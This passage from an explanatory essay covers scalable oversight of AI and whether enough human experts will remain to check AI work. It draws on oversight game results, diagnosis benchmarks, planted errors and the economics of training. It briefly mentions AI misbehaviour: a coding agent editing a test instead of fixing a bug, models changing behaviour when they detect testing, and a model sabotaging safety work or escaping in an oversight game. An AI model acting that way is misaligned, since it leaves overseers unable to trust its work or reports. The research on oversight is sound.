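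The researchers also considered supervising in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next. Suppose the final system is 500 general points above the first overseer, and a game favours the overseer by 200 points when both sides are equally able. If each general point is worth one point in the game, the formula gives these chances:

| Stages | Overseer's position in each game | Chance of winning each game | Chance of winning them all |
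|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points behind | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 points behind | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 33 points ahead | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 75 points ahead | 61% | 14% |

More stages make each game easier, but a single loss makes the whole chain fail, so two stages work best here. Engels and colleagues used the slopes they measured to estimate the chance of success with the best number of stages and a 400-point gap in general ability. It was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for hidden faults and 9.4% for the escape game, and it was lower for larger gaps.

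Debate's lead is less impressive than it looks because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. All the players were AI systems, and the debates relied on the assumption that the two debaters would not cooperate to deceive the judge. The exact percentages probably won't carry over to a hospital or a law firm. But the model does show why a supervisor can become less effective without losing any skill, or even while improving, if the AI improves faster.

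### Who says which answers are right

All of these experiments needed correct answers to compare against. People who had read the stories supplied the answers for Khan and colleagues' debates, and scientists supplied them for GPQA. Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements themselves. Elasky and colleagues suggest relying on a critic only after checking that it recognises errors better than the judge does, which also requires cases with known answers.

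*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that scalable oversight is meant for tasks that people struggle to evaluate, so people also struggle to tell whether it has worked. Researchers can test a method on tasks with known answers and hope that it works elsewhere, but Elasky and colleagues say it is still a hypothesis that their findings transfer to work no program can check.

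Suppose a hospital found that junior doctors with an AI critic supervised its diagnostic model as well as specialists did. It could then employ fewer specialists. But when the developer released a new model, the hospital would want to repeat the comparison, which would require specialists or some other way of knowing the right diagnoses.

### Confirmed diagnoses

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a Microsoft study by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), uses 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published with their final diagnoses. Whoever is being tested starts with a few sentences about the patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis. One model has the case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. Another compares the final answer with the published diagnosis.

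*Science* published the peer-reviewed version in October 2026. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, was right on 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 22% without textbooks or online references and 36% with them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

These physicians could not have graded the system accurately by comparing its diagnoses with their own. If the system is right on 83% of cases and a physician on 36%, then the system is right and the physician is wrong on at least 47% of cases, and the physician would mark all of those as errors. Real grading would be more accurate, because some physicians would recognise the correct diagnosis once they saw it. But grading against the published diagnoses avoids the problem altogether, so it works even when the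 AI is well ahead of the doctors it is compared with.

The comparison was a little unfair to doctors. Hospitals normally give cases like these to specialists or teams, an objection that *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) repeats from TechCrunch. The study tested only individual physicians and used only simulated patients.

Experts also did more of the work than the automated grading suggests. Doctors had to reach and confirm the 304 diagnoses, and physicians wrote the scale that the grading model used. Nori and colleagues then had physicians grade 112 of the answers, and the physicians disagreed with the model on five. Most of this work needs to be done only once, because the same cases can test every new model, at least until the answers leak into training data. The researchers held back the 56 most recent cases to guard against such leaks.

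Journals mostly publish solved cases, so a test built from those cases can't cover diseases that doctors still fail to identify. Microsoft now plans a study with real patients in Boston that will compare the system's assessments with those of physicians. When the two disagree, researchers will need to follow the patient to learn which was right.

### Waiting for the outcome

In principle, evaluators can follow patients to check any diagnosis that later events confirm. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study that graded an OpenAI model's diagnoses of actual emergency cases at three points, from arrival to admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors. Hospitals have many records of such cases, so they could run tests like this regularly.

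The delay is a bigger problem when the outcome takes years to appear. In the Swedish breast screening trial, the researchers waited more than three years after the last mammograms to report the rate of cancers found between screenings. A hospital that learns in 2030 that its 2026 model missed cancers will probably have changed models several times by then.

Acting on a judgement can also hide whether it was right. If a surgeon removes a growth because software flagged it, nobody finds out whether it would have become cancer. In law, winning a case doesn't prove that a brief was better, because the weaker brief sometimes wins. Waiting for outcomes doesn't help with mistakes that must not happen even once, such as releasing a model that later sabotages its developer's safety work.

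### Planting errors

Someone who plants an error knows the right answer immediately. Engels and colleagues' study uses this method in a game with hidden faults. A planted fault counts only if the program still passes its ordinary tests but gives a wrong output on an input the model has chosen. Software can confirm both conditions, so no expert has to examine the program. But the researchers say the faults were often obvious to people, so a reviewer who finds them all might still miss a subtle one.

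Outside programming, experts are usually needed to confirm that a planted error is really an error. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 expert raters scored teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI's scores to look at. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points to see whether the raters would notice. They kept only 26 planted errors, after dropping cases where the experts had no clear consensus or where noticing the error required knowledge from outside the video. It was sensible not to count disputed errors against the raters, but the exclusions also removed the judgements for which expertise matters most.

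### Reading the model's reasoning

A supervisor may not have to judge the work if the model's reasoning reveals a problem. If a coding agent writes in its reasoning that it can't fix a bug and will change the test instead, anyone who reads that can reject the result without understanding the program. Researchers can also look for signs of deception in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it produces an answer.

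The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed 25 experts about such methods for a report, which it summarises in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*. The report concludes that the methods mostly work well on current systems but depend on features that developers may not keep. For example, models currently do much of their reasoning in readable text, but a new design could move it into internal states that nobody can read. The experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant. AISI found more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse, and warns that some of the loss could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track the features these methods rely on.

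Frontier models already increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, which makes planted tests of the models less trustworthy.

Even if a model's reasoning stays readable, it is better evidence of dishonesty than of error. A model that honestly mistakes one disease for another will give a plausible explanation, and the reader needs medical knowledge to find the mistake. Internal activations have a similar limit, because researchers need examples they already know to be false to learn which patterns go with false statements.

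### Saving experts' time instead of replacing them

Bowman and colleagues hoped that sandwiching would eventually produce methods so trustworthy that "we will no longer need the experts". The evidence so far better supports the more modest aim of getting more supervision out of each hour of an expert's time. People with AI help improved in most of these experiments, but they came close to expert performance only when they mainly lacked access to a text.

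One way to save experts' time is to send them only the cases where they are likely to judge better than the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of fact-checking, human raters got the examples on which the AI was less confident, and they were significantly more accurate than the AI on those examples. But under such a system, a person may never see the errors that the AI makes confidently.

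Another approach is to break a long argument into steps, so that a person has to check only a few of them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also accounts for mistakes people make while checking. Suppose a check done correctly lets a false claim through at most 30% of the time, and the person makes a mistake in the check at most 10% of the time. A false claim then passes one check at most 40% of the time, and five independent checks at most about 1% of the time. If the person misunderstands the same concept in every check, the checks aren't independent and the real figure could be much higher.

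Experts could also audit a random sample of what non-experts approve. If about 5% of approvals are mistaken, an expert who grades 400 approvals can estimate that rate to within about two percentage points, whether the non-experts approved ten thousand answers or ten million. At half an hour per answer, this takes 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's time. Experts would have to repeat the audit for each new model, and it wouldn't find mistakes outside the sample, but it would take far less of their time than reviewing everything.

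This kind of supervision reduces the hours of expert work needed, but not the range of expertise. A company whose model gives advice in 50 medical specialities would need five weeks from a specialist in each, because a dermatologist can't audit the cardiology answers. So even if the method works well, someone has to keep training people in all 50.

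## How fast the number of experts could fall, and how fast AI is improving

Whether anyone keeps training those specialists depends largely on who pays for it. Junior work is valuable both for its output and for what it teaches the person doing it (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026), and many employers have used the income from the work to cover the cost of the teaching. If AI does the work instead, employers may stop training people even when everyone involved would gain from the training.

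### Why a firm may stop training beginners

The economist Gary Becker explained that firms are reluctant to teach general skills because a rival can hire the person as soon as they are trained. *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano on Silicon Continent, describes how professional firms got around this. A law firm could bill a first-year associate's contract reviews at $400 to $600 an hour, so it recovered its costs while the associate was still learning.

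Suppose a firm spends $500,000 in salary and partners' time to train a lawyer, whose routine work brings in $550,000 over the same years. The firm makes $50,000. If AI then takes over much of the routine work and the trainee brings in only $300,000, the firm loses $200,000. The training may still be well worth doing, because the lawyer will produce, say, $1 million more over a career than someone without it. But the firm can't count on getting any of that million, since the lawyer may leave for a rival. The lawyer might be willing to borrow the $200,000 to pay for the training, but a bank may not lend it, because it can't repossess a skill if the lawyer defaults.

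In *AI could mark the end of young people learning on the job*, Soundararajan urges employers to keep giving work to juniors even when AI would do it faster. This is good advice for a profession as a whole, but a single firm that follows it bears the cost, and its competitors can hire the people it trained.

### When juniors can no longer pay with routine work

Garicano and Rayo (2025) model this bargain mathematically in *Training in the Age of AI*. They assume that juniors can't afford to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so juniors accept wages below the value of their work in exchange for it. AI can now do much of that work almost for free. As Rayo says in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing".

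But AI can also make a trained expert more productive, which makes training more valuable. The outcome depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio, the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to do better than AI. If the ratio is above *e*, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is lower, training gets shorter and further advances in AI may end it.

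A simplified calculation shows where *e* comes from. A junior can leave at any time and earn whatever they have already learned to produce, so the firm has to keep teaching enough to make staying worthwhile. This requires the junior's output to grow each year at the discount rate, which measures how much people prefer money now to money later. A longer training period gives the firm more years of cheap work, but the junior's output must then start lower. If *Y* is an expert's yearly output, *T* is the length of training in years and *r* is the discount rate, then

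value of the junior's work to the firm = *Y* × *T* × e^(−*rT*)

This is largest when *T* is 1/*r*. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the firm does best with ten years of training, during which the junior's output grows by a factor of *e*. AI affects this plan only if it can do work at or above the junior's starting level. The junior then has to start at a higher level and has less left to learn.

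| Expert's yearly output | Output of a novice who just beats AI | Ratio | Length of training | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $60,000 | 5.0 | 10 years | $1.10 million |
| $300,000 | $200,000 | 1.5 | 4.1 years | $0.81 million |
| $300,000 | $270,000 | 1.1 | 1.1 years | $0.28 million |
| $600,000 | $200,000 | 3.0 | 10 years | $2.21 million |

These invented figures leave out the junior's living costs and the time partners spend teaching. If the teaching cost $500,000, the firm would stop training somewhere between the second and third rows, while its experts were still more productive than AI. A profession can therefore stop training new experts before AI overtakes the ones it has. In the last row, AI doubles what an expert can do, and training is worth more to the firm than in any other row.

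Nobody has yet measured the ratio for a real profession. The model fits law and finance better than medicine, where public money often pays for training. Rayo suggests that trainees could agree to lower pay after they qualify, governments could offer grants or loans, or universities could teach students enough to outperform AI on their first day of work. Universities would have to teach more each time AI improved. A subsidy deals more directly with a cost that the firm can't recover. Singapore already refunds up to 90% of wages when employers provide certified training, according to Silicon Continent.

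### When juniors learn from weaker experts

Even if the number of trainees stays the same, the next generation may learn less. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Experts need novices for the routine tasks that machines can't do. Novices have only their labour to offer in exchange for training. Each novice works for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. The economy grows because the best experts each train more than one successor, while the least skilled experts drop out.

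When machines take over some of the routine work, output rises immediately, but the best experts now need fewer novices. The displaced novices still find jobs, with weaker experts, and therefore learn less. In one of Ide's illustrations, machines are twice as productive as novices and take over about 30% of the work that novices used to do. The formulas give these results:

| Periods after the change | Output compared with no automation |
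|---|---|
| 0 | 68% higher |
| 1 | 41% higher |
| 2 | 19% higher |
| 3 | about the same |
| 4 | 16% lower |

The illustration's discount factor suggests that each period lasts about ten years, so the gain would disappear after three decades. In this version of the model, automation always raises output at first and lowers it eventually, but it makes society worse off overall only if people care enough about the future.

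The result can reverse if AI saves experts so much time that they take on many more projects, because they might then hire more novices in total even though each project needs fewer. Automating tasks that teach novices nothing also does no harm. Ide thinks the evidence on junior hiring so far points towards displacement, but acknowledges that it doesn't show where the displaced juniors go.

There is better evidence that a first job matters. Ide cites research showing that economists who graduate into a weak academic job market start at lower-ranked institutions, with lasting effects on their research output.

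An October 2025 version of Ide's paper estimated the possible size of the effect in the United States. If AI automated 30% of entry-level work, annual growth would fall by about 0.35 percentage points from an assumed 2%. The slower growth would cancel out a one-off productivity gain of 7% within 20 years and leave output about 14% lower by 2100 than without AI. Ide says this is not a forecast, and it leaves out discoveries that AI might help make. Those could easily outweigh the lost growth, so the estimate is a poor guide to the economy in 2100. The mechanism matters more for supervision than the estimate does, because a profession could keep all its members and still become worse at catching AI's mistakes.

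### Whether AI could train people faster

AI tutors and simulated practice might replace the lost junior work and produce experts sooner. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which students with a well-designed AI tutor learned more, in less time, than students in an active-learning class. The tutor made students work through the reasoning themselves instead of giving them the answer. The researchers tested them straight after the lessons, so the trial doesn't show what the students could do later without the tutor. But *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* found that some of AI's benefit lasted a week.

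Older technology also gives some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' problem-solving skills. But a student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, while a chatbot can do the whole problem.

These studies concern lessons lasting hours or weeks, but becoming an expert takes years. Juniors also learn from the people around them. In research that Ide cites, young engineers at a large company got more feedback when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code. An AI tutor might learn to give similar feedback, but employers would still have to pay for the years in which a junior brings in less than they cost. In Ide's 2025 version, if experts can later get advice from AI, juniors also have less reason to put up with years of hard work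 and low pay to learn the same things themselves.

The benefit of faster training depends on what limits the supply of experts. Suppose a profession has 1,000 training posts and training takes ten years, so 100 people qualify each year. If employers cut the posts to 810 and AI shortens training to 8.1 years, 100 people still qualify each year. This could work in hospitals, where funders pay for a fixed number of posts. But if employers hire 19% fewer beginners each year, faster training gives the profession only a one-time boost as those beginners qualify sooner, and the number of new experts each year is still 19% lower afterward.

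### How quickly a profession shrinks

Suppose a profession has 3,000 experts. Each year one in thirty of them retires, and 100 new experts have always replaced the 100 who leave. If only 81 now enter, the profession has 2,981 experts after one year. The decline then slows slightly, because a smaller profession has fewer people to retire. If entry falls by a share *c*, the share of experts left after *t* years is

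1 − *c* × (1 − (29/30)^*t*)

The table uses this formula and a few variations.

| | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry falls by 19% | 97% | 94.5% | 91% |
| Entry falls by half | 92% | 86% | 75% |
| Entry stops completely | 84% | 71% | 51% |
| 19% fewer start a ten-year training | 100% | 100% | 94.5% |
| Entry falls by 19% and one in twenty leaves each year | 90% | 82% | 70% |

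All these figures are hypothetical. The 19% comes from the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which measured a shortfall in young people's employment in exposed jobs, not a fall in the number who become experts. The retirement rate is also a simplification. If 100 people retired every year even as the profession shrank, a 19% cut in entry would leave 87% of the experts after 20 years instead of 91%.

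Long training delays the effect of a fall in new trainees. If 19% fewer people start a ten-year training programme this year, those already in training will keep qualifying at the old rate, and the fall won't affect the number of experts until the late 2030s. A profession that tracks only its total membership will notice a decade late, and a correction will then take another decade to have any effect.

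Early departures shrink a profession much faster because they remove people who are already trained. If one expert in twenty leaves each year instead of one in thirty, the profession at first shrinks as quickly as it would if entry fell by half. Translation may be an example. Translators' share of American employment has fallen markedly in the last five years and is now almost 20% below its peak. Early departures probably contributed, because at the normal retirement rate a profession would take more than six years to shrink that much even if nobody joined it.

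Even in the worst rows of the table, the number of experts falls over many years, while the amount of work to supervise can grow much faster. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of code changes tripled in little more than a year. Losing 3% of its members in five years is a much smaller problem for a profession than a tripled workload.

### How soon AI might overtake experts

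In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, expect an AI able to replace the best AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By "replace" they mean roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

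Their main new evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and it guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration.

Forecasts from this group have changed a lot in one year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario, AI 2027, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, METR's estimate implied that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. New evidence could again move the dates by years in either direction.

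Other forecasters expect a longer wait. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). The researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), but he also sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%.

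Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine when its effects arrive. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, an AI that can replace AI researchers in 2027 might still need lawyers and doctors to check its legal and medical work for years.

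Since 2019, the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months. Length here means how long a task takes a person, and the tasks are mainly in software and research engineering. If that rate continued for five years, the length would grow by a factor of about 380. Over the same period, a 19% cut in the number of people entering a profession would shrink it by 3%.

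Tasks that AI completes half the time still need a lot of checking. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis in which the tasks AI completes 80% of the time are about a quarter as long as those it completes half the time. If task length keeps doubling at the same rate, AI would reach 80% on the longer tasks only 14 months after reaching 50%. The delay would be longer and much less certain for work that has to be right nearly every time.

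### Which runs out first

The next table shows the share of experts left at the end of each year the forecasts mention, assuming that entry drops at the end of 2026.

| Forecast event | Entry falls by 19% | Entry falls by half | Entry falls by 19% and one in twenty leaves each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can replace the best AI researchers, 2027 | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Superintelligence, 2030 | 98% | 94% | 91% |
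| Full automation, 2040 | 93% | 81% | 76% |

If AI overtakes experts across most professions in 2027 or 2030, nearly all of today's experts will still be working. Training more beginners now would add few experts, because most of them would not qualify in time. Developers would get more from using existing experts well, for example to test scalable oversight methods while those experts can still tell whether the methods work.

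If full automation comes in 2040, the training pipeline matters a great deal. A profession could lose a fifth of its experts by then, or a quarter if people also leave early, while the amount of AI work to check grows. The remaining experts might also be less skilled if more of them learned from weaker mentors or with AI doing the hard parts. If institutions change as slowly as Kapoor and colleagues expect, hospitals and courts may need qualified people to sign off on AI's work even after the models have become more accurate.

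Forecasts that AI will soon do experts' work can reduce the number of experts if people believe them. A student has less reason to begin twelve years of medical training, and a law firm has less reason to train an associate, if AI may do the job before the investment pays off. Hinton's forecast may have slightly reduced the number of radiologists in this way.

People who take short forecasts seriously still have reason to keep training experts. Someone who gives even odds that AI will surpass every expert before 2029 still sees a 50% chance that it won't. If AI does overtake the experts that soon, a few years of salaries and teaching will have been wasted, and the trainees will face a hard change of career. Stopping training when experts are still needed would have longer-lasting effects. A profession that admitted no new experts for five years and then returned to its old rate of entry would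 have 84% of its original experts after the five years and still only 89% ten years later.
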